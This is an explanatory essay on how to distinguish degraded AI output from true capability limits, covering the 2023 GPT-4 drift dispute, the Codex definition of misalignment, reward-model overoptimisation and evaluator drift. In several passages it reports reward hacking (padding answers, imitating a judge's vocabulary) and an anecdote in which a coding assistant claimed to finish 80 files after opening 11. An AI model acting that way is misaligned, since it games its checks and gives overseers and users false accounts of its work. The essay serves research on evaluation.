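# Telling degraded output from capability limits in optimised AI models

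## What separates poor work from inability

A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text so far. Developers train these models to raise a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for true quality, which is how well the output serves its purpose. Estimating true quality requires a measure that training did not push upwards.

When a model produces a thin essay, or a program that does half of what the user asked for, it may have a capability limit, meaning that the failure remains under every reasonable attempt to get better work from it. Or the output may be degraded, meaning that it is worse than work the same model demonstrably can produce on the same task. A user who has run into a capability limit needs a stronger model or a human expert. A different prompt may be enough to improve degraded output, but a lasting fix has to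 come from the developer who chose the proxy reward. The two kinds of failure look alike on the page, and a 2023 dispute shows how people confuse them.

### The prime-number dispute

In the summer of 2023, many users of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, believed that it had got worse since its release in March. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. They put the same questions to two versions of the model that OpenAI offered programmers, one from March and one from June. In the first edition of the paper, they asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and the result spread widely online. The March version answered correctly 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

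All 500 numbers were prime, so a model would get full marks by always answering "yes" and none by always answering "no", as Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They ran a second test on 500 composite numbers in the same range, each the product of two primes greater than 30, so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of these prime, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. GPT-3.5, the older model, had switched in the opposite direction. They interpreted the results as showing that none of the four versions could test whether a number was prime, and that the default guess had changed between March and June.

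The revised edition of the paper has different figures, and people who cite the dispute often mix up the two sets. For that edition, Chen and colleagues used 1,000 questions, half on primes and half on composites, drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A model that gives the same answer every time would score about as well as the June version on a balanced set, and the June version did call almost every number composite. The March version may have done some arithmetic, though perhaps not much. About two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, so a rule that called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84%. That estimate comes from a simple count that neither side of the dispute made. The match may be a coincidence, but it fits the samples that Chen and colleagues printed,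 in which the March version dealt correctly with numbers divisible by 2 or 5 and then wrongly stated that 3 does not divide 4,323. Such a rule would also explain why the March version did so badly on composites without small factors.

The default guess had changed, and so had the models' response to chain-of-thought prompting, in which Chen and colleagues asked them to reason step by step before answering. The March version did so, and the instruction raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version did not follow the instruction and gave only a verdict, so the average answer shrank from 638.3 characters in March to 3.9 in June. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change but thought it did not matter for primes, because even the March version tended to list the divisors to try and then give a result without dividing by any of them.

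Their reply has less force against another test in the revised edition, in which the models had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. A happy number is one that eventually reaches 1 if you keep replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits. When told to write out its steps, GPT-4 scored 83.6% in March but only 35.2% in June. The instruction had raised the March score from 27.0%, but it added only 3.2 points in June because the model mostly skipped the steps. So the update lowered accuracy by suppressing working that had helped the March version. The test can't show whether the June version could still have done the sums if a different prompt had made it write them out, because it tried only one instruction, which the model mostly ignored.

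The coding test is the clearest case of a habit that looks like an inability. Chen and colleagues sent the models' answers to 50 easy programming problems directly to an automatic judge, and the share that ran and passed fell from 52.0% in March to 10.0% in June. The June version had begun to wrap its code in quotation marks that format it for display on a web page, and the judge could not run code wrapped this way. With the extra text removed, the June version passed 70%, against 52% in March. The same answers therefore show either a 42-point fall or an 18-point rise, depending on whether that text is removed before judging. Formatting also hurt the March version in a question-answering pipeline, where it matched the reference answer only 1.2% of the time, against 37.8% in June, partly because the software could not parse its replies.

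Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the paper contained no evidence of lost capability. That is right for the first edition, but they had no means of testing the stronger claim that GPT-4 had lost no capability. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added that users needed slightly different prompts to elicit the capability. That may well be true of code, but it cannot be true of primes, because by their own account there had been no capability to elicit.

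### How training produces ability and habit

The reply relied on a distinction between capability (what a model can do) and behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). This distinction roughly follows how developers build these systems.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. This takes months for the largest models. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge, but it continues a text in the manner it began, so it may add to a list of questions instead of answering them.

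Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples. It turns a model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Developers fine-tune often because it takes less compute than the initial training, but improving one behaviour may cause unwanted changes in others.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and the developer adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to predict which answers people prefer. This prediction is used as the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the answer by checking it, for instance by comparing the last line of a mathematical solution with the known result or by running tests on code. Both scores are proxy rewards,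 because an answer can please people without being good, and code can pass tests without doing what its user needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2023 that chatbots get their capabilities from pretraining, and that fine-tuning can bring those capabilities out or suppress them. If so, capability should stay much the same from one update to the next while behaviour varies widely. This was a reasonable account of GPT-4. Developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning after pretraining, so an update today may change capability as well as behaviour, though researchers disagree about how much of the resulting skill is new.

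### The Codex definition

OpenAI had tried to define the distinction two years before the dispute. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) presented Codex, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code from GitHub. Codex was trained without RLHF, only to predict what comes next. This is an imperfect measure of quality, because much of the code on GitHub contains mistakes. The researchers therefore expected Codex to continue confused code with more confused code, even when it was able to write better code.

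They called a model misaligned with its user when it fails in this way, and they gave sufficient conditions that an experimenter can check. Suppose a model outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A. The model is misaligned if

1. it is capable of outputting A instead, and
2. it is capable of distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

If the model cannot do A at all, it is merely incompetent. The paper counts a model as capable of a task if some technique that draws on what is already in the model, such as a better prompt or fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, gets it to perform the task. It also counts the model as capable if it succeeds at another task that it could not do without being able to do the original one.

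It is hard to infer an ability from a model's performance on another task without looking inside the model. A model that adds three-digit numbers correctly can presumably add single digits, but an observer who sees only inputs and outputs does not know whether single-digit addition is a separate step that the model could perform on request. Getting the model to do the task itself gives that observer better evidence.

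To test the definition, Chen, Tworek and colleagues used 158 problems from HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks they had written by hand, each with tests that check whether a solution works. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a loop that runs one step too far or a single mistyped character, so that the code runs but gives the wrong answer. They then asked Codex to solve each problem after showing it three correct solutions to other problems, three buggy ones, or no examples. Some prompts also included an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

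Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones. The instruction helped a little but did not close the gap. The examples always came from other problems, so the correct ones revealed no part of the solution, and the researchers could treat performance after them as a sign of what the model could do. Even with no examples, Codex did significantly worse than it did after correct ones.

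The gap between the two conditions grew with model size. A larger model writes better code, but it is probably also more prone to imitate the style of the text in its prompt, including bad work. Chen, Tworek and colleagues inferred that the problem would persist, and might get worse, with more data, more parameters and longer training. A more modest conclusion is that bad work from a strong model is weaker evidence of inability than the same work from a small one.

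Two steps in the argument are less secure than the rest. First, the researchers did not measure whether Codex could tell the two situations apart. They assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to detect the instruction, which is plausible for a sentence in plain English. Second, the buggy examples might have disrupted the model as an unfamiliar input would, in which case it could not write good code in that setting and the failure was a kind of incapacity after all. The researchers thought this unlikely to matter much, since GitHub is full of poor code and they had chosen bugs of a common sort. The experiment establishes that a model can have ability which its output does not show. But Codex is an old system trained by prediction alone, so the experiment does not establish how this gap behaves in models trained with RLHF or RLVR.

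### When the user wants several things

The researchers conceded in a footnote that the definition had problems. The most important one here is that A and B are single properties, such as "working code" and "buggy code", while users want many properties at once. A user may prefer working code to buggy code, all else being equal, but also want the code to be short, easy to read and quick to arrive. Suppose a model writes a clear program with a bug in it when it could have written a correct program that nobody can follow. It was able to avoid the bug, but it may not have been able to produce something its user would have liked better.

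Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 on 100 sensitive questions that the model was not supposed to answer. The share it answered directly fell from 21.0% to 5.0%, and from 78.0% to 31.0% when they wrapped the questions in a well-known trick for getting round a model's restrictions. The March version had given a paragraph of reasons for refusing, while the June version just apologised. The June version was therefore worse at explaining its refusals but much better at resisting misuse. Someone who measured only the explanations would report a decline, but would have no grounds for saying that the model could have done better overall.

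One could repair the definition by letting A stand for the best answer by the user's own standards and B for everything worse. That is correct but hard to test, and a narrow property is enough for many purposes, probably including the Codex experiment. Correcting a mistyped character doesn't make a program longer or harder to read, so the corrected program is better in one respect and worse in none, and nobody has to decide how much each quality is worth. When an alternative is better in some respects and worse in others, someone has to compare the two outputs as wholes, with the user's priorities in mind.

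How often a model succeeds also matters. Codex had a 0.9 chance of solving one HumanEval problem in a single attempt, a 0.17 chance on another and a 0.005 chance on a third. It can solve all three in the sense that it sometimes writes a correct program, but few people would say it was holding back when it failed the third. A claim of unused ability should therefore include a success rate and cover a class of tasks, because a lucky success on one task can be mistaken for ability if the model gets enough attempts.

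With these changes, an output is degraded if, on the same kind of task and without extra information about the answer, the same frozen model (a fixed version that can be tested later) can regularly produce an output that the user would prefer on balance. The condition about extra information excludes hints, because a new prompt that would also have helped a competent person solve the problem may have supplied the missing ability itself.

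This wording omits the Codex requirement that the model be able to tell what the user wants, because that requirement bears on a different question. If a user wants ten pages but doesn't say so, and the model writes three paragraphs, it has produced less than it could, but the fault is in the request and a clearer one fixes it. If the user did ask for ten pages, and the model can follow such requests, the shortfall needs another explanation.

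### Four explanations for poor work

Someone who notices that a model's work is poor, or poorer than it used to be, has four explanations to tell apart.

- A capability limit. The model cannot do the task to the required standard, and better prompts, more attempts, suitable tools or light training do not change this.
- Degradation through optimisation. The model can do better, but training towards a proxy reward has made the worse output more likely, for instance because it looks finished or pleases at first sight.
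- A changed service. The product has kept its name while the company has replaced the model behind it, or altered its settings or the hidden instructions that accompany each request.
- A changed judge. The output is as good as before, and the person or program that assesses it has become stricter, or has begun to look for different things.

The last two explanations dominated the argument in 2023. The GPT-4 service had certainly changed, and OpenAI acknowledged that an update might make performance worse on some tasks even as most measures improved. According to a widely shared rumour, OpenAI had deliberately lowered quality to save computing costs. The company denied this, and Narayanan and Kapoor found no support for it in the paper. Willison (2023), in *20th July 2023*, an entry on his weblog, thought it more likely that users' judgement had changed, and that they were noticing more of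 the flaws now that the novelty had worn off. Both explanations can be true at once, and a badly chosen test can make a model appear to have declined when neither is true.

Degradation through optimisation can also coincide with a change in the service, since new fine-tuning often reaches users through an update. But a change in the service concerns which model the user is talking to, whereas degradation means that the model's output falls short of its own ability. This can be true of a model from the day of its release, even if it never changes.

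A capability limit and degradation are harder to separate, because one failure can contain both. Let *Q* be the quality that a task requires, *C* the best quality the frozen model can reach under every reasonable attempt, and *D* the quality of what it delivered. If *D* is below *C* and *C* is below *Q*, the total shortfall splits in two:

*Q* − *D* = (*Q* − *C*) + (*C* − *D*)

*Q* − *C* is the part of the shortfall due to the capability limit, and *C* − *D* is the part due to degradation. For example, a market analysis might need 90 points out of 100 to be usable. The model delivers one worth 50 and, after much prompting, one worth 70. Twenty points of the shortfall were unused ability. The other twenty appear to be beyond the model's ability, so the analysis is still unusable even with the better prompt.

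A tester can't observe *C* directly, but can bound both the degradation and the capability shortfall using the best result found so far, which a better prompt might still beat. If the measure of quality is sound, the degradation is at least the gap between the delivered work and that best result, and the capability shortfall is at most the gap between the best result and *Q*. Finding better work proves that ability went unused, while repeated failure to find it makes a limit more likely but never quite proves one.

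Training can also turn a capability limit on one task into degraded output on another. When a task is beyond a model's ability, none of its answers are good, so the only ones that can score highly are those that look right to an imperfect checker. Training then reinforces whatever makes them look right, and the resulting habit may carry over to easier tasks that the model could have done properly.

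Training can also turn degradation into a limit. If fine-tuning suppresses a skill, as the June update may have done with GPT-4's habit of working through its sums, then a suitable prompt or a little retraining should bring the skill back, and by the Codex criterion the model had it all along. If the training has overwritten the skill, neither will restore it, and the new version has a capability limit that its predecessor lacked, even though optimisation caused the loss. A tester needs continued access to the version in question to find out which has happened, but in 2023 OpenAI maintained its snapshots of GPT-4 for only a few months.

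## How optimising a proxy can lower quality

Developers optimise proxy rewards because this usually improves a model's work, at least at first. Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In machine learning, this happens as overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The same process can first help and then harm, which is easiest to see in a method that involves no training.

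### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers to the same prompt, and a scoring program returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The model does not change. A larger *n* means stronger optimisation, because the returned answer is chosen from more candidates.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The model writes a good answer (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The bad answer has a feature that the proxy overvalues, so it gets a proxy reward of 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the good answer and 0.48 for the mediocre one. The proxy would look reliable in a check on ordinary output, because it ranks the good answer above the mediocre one and the bad answer rarely appears.

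The effect of best-of-*n* on average quality can be calculated. Quality rises from 0.743 for a single answer to 0.844 at *n* = 4, because good answers are chosen over most of the mediocre ones. It then falls, because the bad answer is chosen whenever it appears among the samples, and it appears more often as *n* grows. By *n* = 19 average quality is below its starting value. By *n* = 100 there is an 87% chance that at least one sample is bad, and average quality is down to 0.47, although the average proxy reward has risen throughout.

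Quality improves at first because the proxy gets something right about common answers, but this gain is limited. The proxy also overrates a rare answer, which hardly matters until optimisation makes that answer common and quality falls. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect more gradually. Each round starts with a model that favours high-scoring answers more than the previous round's model did, so an answer that was once very rare can become common.

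The result at *n* = 100 is degraded output in the strict sense, because the same frozen model still writes the good answer in about half its attempts. A poor result after reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because training may have overwritten the skill.

### The fitted curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality rises and then falls as OpenAI language models are optimised against a proxy. They needed far more quality judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model, the kind of model that supplies the score in RLHF. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and they defined its scores as true quality. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised models of the GPT-3 family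 against each proxy, by best-of-*n* or by reinforcement learning, and recorded how the gold score changed.

They also needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved a model from its starting point, and they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an answer *y* that the optimised model gives with probability π(*y*) and the starting model gave with probability π₀(*y*), take the natural logarithm of the ratio, and average it over answers from the optimised model:

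KL = average of log [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)]

The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the optimised model favours answers that the starting model seldom gave. For best-of-*n*, the researchers used the formula KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is strictly speaking an upper bound. In the example with three answers, KL can't exceed log 50, or about 3.9, however large *n* is, because the winning answer had a 1 in 50 chance under the starting model.

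With *d* as the square root of KL, and the starting model's gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α determines how much quality rises at first, and β determines how strongly it is pulled back down. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so quality held up longer when optimising against them. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula when they had seen results only up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

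Suppose, with invented coefficients, that α = 1 and β = 0.25. Best-of-*n* then gives these values:

| *d* | KL | *n* (approximate) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

Quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) = 2 and returns to its starting level at *d* = α/β = 4. Six samples give three quarters of the maximum gain, but the gain disappears entirely only at 24 million samples. The last row is well beyond the range Gao and colleagues tested, which ended at a *d* of about 3.2.

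The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), but its coefficients come from a separate fit, so the invented ones can't be used here. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL than best-of-*n* for the same gain, so KL is a poor way to compare optimisation between the two methods. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

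The researchers compared models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not overoptimise more. It started out better and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL. In the Codex experiments, by contrast, the effect of buggy examples grew with model size. Two sizes are too few to settle whether larger models overoptimise more, but they give no reason to assume that a bigger model is always further past its peak.

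### Why noise alone does not cause a decline

It is tempting to think that any inaccuracy in the proxy will eventually lower quality, but random error does not have to. Suppose the proxy reward *P* equals the true quality *X* plus independent noise *Z*, and that both are normally distributed. For every point by which selection raises *P*, it raises *X* on average by

Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*))

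If the two variances are equal, true quality keeps rising, but only half as much as the proxy reward. For quality to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse in the direction optimisation pushes. Gao and colleagues gave length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They expected errors of this kind to be the main cause of the decline they saw, but did not measure this directly.

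Human graders sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want. Using a gold model also leaves out this kind of mistake, because the gold score is correct by definition. With real graders, the gap between proxy reward and true quality could therefore be larger than these curves suggest.

### How much data, and which judge

Human comparisons are expensive, so it matters how much optimisation a given number of them can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed an idealised version of the problem with *M* comparisons and a limit *K* on the KL divergence. They proved that the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

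√min(log *M*, *K*)

The smaller of *K* and log *M* sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation has no more information about quality to use and may only exploit the proxy's mistakes. More data helps very slowly, because under this rule doubling the gain would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gain depends on *M*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log *M* accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, against 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. Plain log *M* accounted for 99.0%, so it is less certain that the gain follows the square root than that it grows slowly with *M*. They selected from or reweighted a fixed pool of answers,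 and have not yet repeated the test with a model in training.

A more accurate judge does not always train a better model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared "thinking" judges, which reason in writing before giving a verdict, with judges that give only the verdict. The task was creative writing, and the gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge that the researchers had trained on votes for stories on Reddit. On a fixed set of story pairs, the thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size. But when each judge supplied the reward for training a writing model, the verdict-only judge produced the better peak result in seven of eight matched settings. Writing models trained under thinking judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 rating points against 60. Even among thinking judges, a version with 79.2%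 accuracy trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%.

The comparison doesn't establish that reasoning makes a judge worse, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently and the gold model was itself a verdict-only judge. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two groups, it preferred the verdict-only side's story in 42, or about half. Their gold score is also a very incomplete measure of writing quality, since in one setting 94% of the best-rated stories from the verdict-only side opened with the same line.

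*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite result. Models trained under non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking, while those trained under reasoning judges kept improving according to the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. The improvement was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapid. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had found effective strategies for earning high rewards, which may not be the same as writing better answers. The gold judge was also a reasoning model, so in both experiments the judges that worked better for training resembled the gold judge in format. Shared scoring preferences might therefore explain part of each result. It is clearer that a judge's accuracy on ordinary examples does not show how reliable it will be under optimisation.

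### Where the errors lie

Developers can apply optimisation by adjusting a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, or repeatedly revising the standing prompt that accompanies every request. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) compared these three methods using five imaginary outputs and two faulty proxies.

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
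|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

True quality starts at an average of 0.31. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and optimising it by selection produces the familiar rise and fall, with true quality reaching 0.68 and then falling towards 0.10 as output e becomes dominant. With Wahi's stand-in for training, which can shift probability freely among the five outputs, quality rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 by the end of the tested range. The stand-in for prompting can shift probability only in one direction and by a limited amount. It never favours output e exclusively, and quality finishes at 0.60.

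Proxy B overrates the most common output, which is worthless, so optimising it brings no early gain. Choosing the better of just two samples cuts average quality from 0.31 to 0.18. The limited prompting method does no better, ending at 0.04 with a proxy reward of 0.87. A small change to a model can therefore do great harm if the outputs the proxy overrates are already common, while a large change may be harmless if it leads to other outputs. However, Wahi's stand-ins were chosen for mathematical convenience and do not show how often either pattern occurs in real systems.

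Wahi also describes a production system whose prompt was rewritten by an automatic optimiser. The share of the system's explanations that the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new prompt imitated vocabulary that the judge tended to approve. The system's precision at finding defects did not change. The score had become misleading but the work was no worse, so this is reward hacking without degradation.

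### From incentive to fault

The way a model's work degrades depends on what the proxy overvalues, and length is the best-documented case. Complex answers are hard to check, and graders often take length as a sign of thoroughness. A reward model learns this preference from their choices, and the model being trained can then score well easily by adding text. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes experiments in which answers grew longer during training through repetition, elaborate formatting and empty phrases, and in which length accounted for much of the measured improvement. It also cites a test in which reward models for individual reasoning steps gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same.

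Quality can still decline when training corrects for length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports experiments with methods that train directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these results well. A penalty on length changed the balance between quality and KL, but the decline remained and may have got worse. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, list formatting and emojis as other features that a model can exploit.

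Long answers cost money, which gives developers a reason to train models to write shorter ones. If the reward includes a small penalty for every token, a model scores best by stopping as soon as another token would add less to the score than the penalty subtracts. This avoids waste if the score reflects everything the user needs, but if it ignores the value of, say, checking a result, the model will stop too early.

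That argument is sound, but there is much less evidence that cost penalties have produced unfinished work in commercial models. In a Fortune article, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), the Amazon scientist Aditya Singhal blamed excessive pressure for conciseness and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio blamed training that economises on computation, but neither offered measurements. The article also describes an audit of nearly 7,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which a director at the chip company AMD concluded that the tool had begun to stop reasoning early and choose the easiest option. Anthropic attributed this to several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. This gives some support to a link between demanding brevity and shallower work, although there were several causes and nothing in the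 account points to a training reward, so the link between cost penalties in training and early stopping is still a conjecture.

A model loses no reward for an omission that the grader can't detect. For example, a check on the final answer alone gives the same reward to a valid derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Equal rewards alone don't make the incomplete version more likely, but a penalty per token would. So would a grader who deducts marks for visible mistakes, because leaving out a section removes the risk of making a mistake in it.

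The general effect is not new. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human judgements, that learned to satisfy the people watching by only appearing to grasp a ball. For long tasks the evidence is more anecdotal. Nolan repeats a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a user who asked Claude Code to go through 80 files. Claude Code reported that all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11. A reward for convincing reports could teach a model to do this, but the story includes no details of how Anthropic trained the model, so here too the cause is conjecture.

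### When quality does not fall

A proxy that overstates the quality of every answer by 0.1 still ranks the answers perfectly, so selecting by it can never lower true quality. Best-of-*n* depends only on the ranking, and the noisy proxy discussed above ranks answers well enough on average to keep quality rising. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far in describing eventual decline as a structural guarantee when a model optimises a simplified version of what people want.

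A proxy that starts out accurate may become less so as the model changes and begins to produce answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Developers can respond by updating the proxy during training. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that covering the distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model trained for each, raises final quality by β*d* log *k*, provided the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. Huang and colleagues instead updated only a small part of the reward model at every step and gave it information about the internal state of the model in training. This raised the trained model's win rate on a standard dialogue test by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points, though it did not remove the need for an independent measure of quality.

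Weak optimisation also avoids the decline by stopping before the peak. In the worked example, anyone who used fewer than 147 samples would see only improvement. The peak may be further off than a cautious developer expects. When Raychev and colleagues reduced the setting that keeps a writing model close to its starting point from 0.1 to 0.002, the best gold rating rose from under 400 to over 1,100. Within the range they tested, the tighter settings had mainly limited improvement.

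Finally, the proxy may contain a serious error that optimisation never finds. Under Wahi's proxy A, the output with the highest reward and nearly the lowest quality has a starting probability of 0.005. Someone who picks the best of ten samples has about a 5% chance of encountering it, but with a thousand samples they almost certainly will. Whether optimisation finds such an error also depends on the model. Gao and colleagues thought that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

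## Ruling out a changed service and a changed judge

A developer who has used the same coding assistant for months complains that it has become lazy, editing files without reading them and stopping before the job is done. Training may have given the model these habits, but the company may also have changed the service, or the developer may have come to expect more. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training, so it makes sense to start with four things they can compare between then and now.

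1. The version. A product name can refer to several models in turn, as "GPT-4" did in 2023, while a dated name such as gpt-4-0613 should always refer to the same one.
2. The settings. A fixed model does worse work if the company makes it reason for less time, or rewrites the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every request). Changes to the software that handles its files and its record of the conversation can have the same effect.
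3. The prompts. People give harder jobs to a tool they have come to trust, and a program that was small in January may be large by June.
4. The standard of judgement. An answer that impressed someone a year ago may disappoint the same person today.

The standard of judgement is the hardest to check because few people record what used to satisfy them. One large public website has such a record by accident.

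### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses the site's log to test whether people judge the same models more harshly over time.

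The researchers started from 1,795,852 votes cast between 1 May 2023 and 14 August 2024, and kept the 1,260,967 in which both models were frozen. Frozen models were either dated snapshots or open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can keep a copy. They discarded any name that could refer to a changing model, such as gemini-pro. This left 2,231 different pairs of models.

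Suppose a voter perceives the two answers as having quality *q*₁ and *q*₂, and accepts nothing below a threshold *r*. The voter then chooses "both are bad" when

max(*q*₁, *q*₂) < *r*

For a fixed pair of models, this can become more common because *r* has risen, or because voters look more closely and notice more flaws, which lowers *q*₁ and *q*₂. The researchers call voters pickier in either case. The answers could also have got worse for reasons unrelated to the voters, such as harder prompts.

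To measure the change, they fitted an equation to every vote on a pair *p* cast *t* months after the start:

probability of "both are bad" = α*ₚ* + β*t*

Each pair has its own constant α*ₚ*, which absorbs how good its two models are. β therefore reflects only how verdicts on the same pair changed, and the arrival of better models can't affect it. β was 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), compared with an average "both are bad" share of 17.1%. In a simpler check, the share rose in all fourteen pairs that received at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

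Voters who picked a winner did not get worse at identifying the stronger model. In 2024 the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes had a trend of 0.00, with a standard error of 0.13. The ranking was less steady in 2023, when the stronger model's share dropped by as much as 9.4 points, but there were few votes that year, and 92% of all votes date from 2024.

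A steady ranking makes it unlikely that one model in a typical pair had declined while the other had not. But both could have got worse together, as they would if visitors' prompts had become harder. Chen, Zheng and Zhu could check this only indirectly, because the log contains no prompt or answer text, only each prompt's language, length and difficulty tags assigned by a language model. Adjusting for these lowered the trend only to 1.57 points a month, and on easy, single-question English prompts it was still 1.30. To explain the whole rise, unrecorded differences between prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones. That figure depends on an assumption about how much of the voting could be explained by prompts, and under a more generous assumption it falls to 2.7.

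A company might also have run a frozen model with new settings. The researchers checked 40 models for signs of this in the length of their answers, and only 8 counted as stable. Among pairs of those eight, the trend was 1.16 points a month. Changed settings may therefore account for part of the main figure, although these pairs differ from the rest in other ways.

The best evidence that the judges changed comes from following individual voters. The 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, harshness rose by 2.30 points, though this estimate is based on only 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68. The log identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people in an office or family.

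Later newcomers were also harsher. For each month later that people arrived, their first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". They had presumably formed their expectations elsewhere. Voters were not harsher in their next vote after seeing a strong model, so their standards probably rise slowly with experience.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu could correct for the drift because it affected nearly all models. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. The average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Before the correction, anyone tracking these models one at a time would have concluded that 17 of the 18 had got worse. The correction removes whatever the pairs share, including any general rise in the difficulty of prompts,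 so its success does not show that the judges caused the drift. The cause hardly matters, though, to someone who only wants to know whether a particular model has declined.

Meanwhile, the models on the site had improved a lot. A model drawn at random from the August 2024 votes had an expected score of about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

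The data can't establish that better models raised people's standards. The models' average strength rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew over the same months would fit the data equally well. The voters were also people who chose to visit a site for comparing models. The log ends in August 2024, before reasoning models and long coding tasks became common, so it is unknown whether standards have kept rising at the same pace since then.

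Even so, the study gives a rough idea of what a changing judge looks like. The drift was gradual, at under two points a month, and it affected models from every company. Drift like this can't explain why one product seems much worse than it did a fortnight ago while its competitors seem the same.

### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

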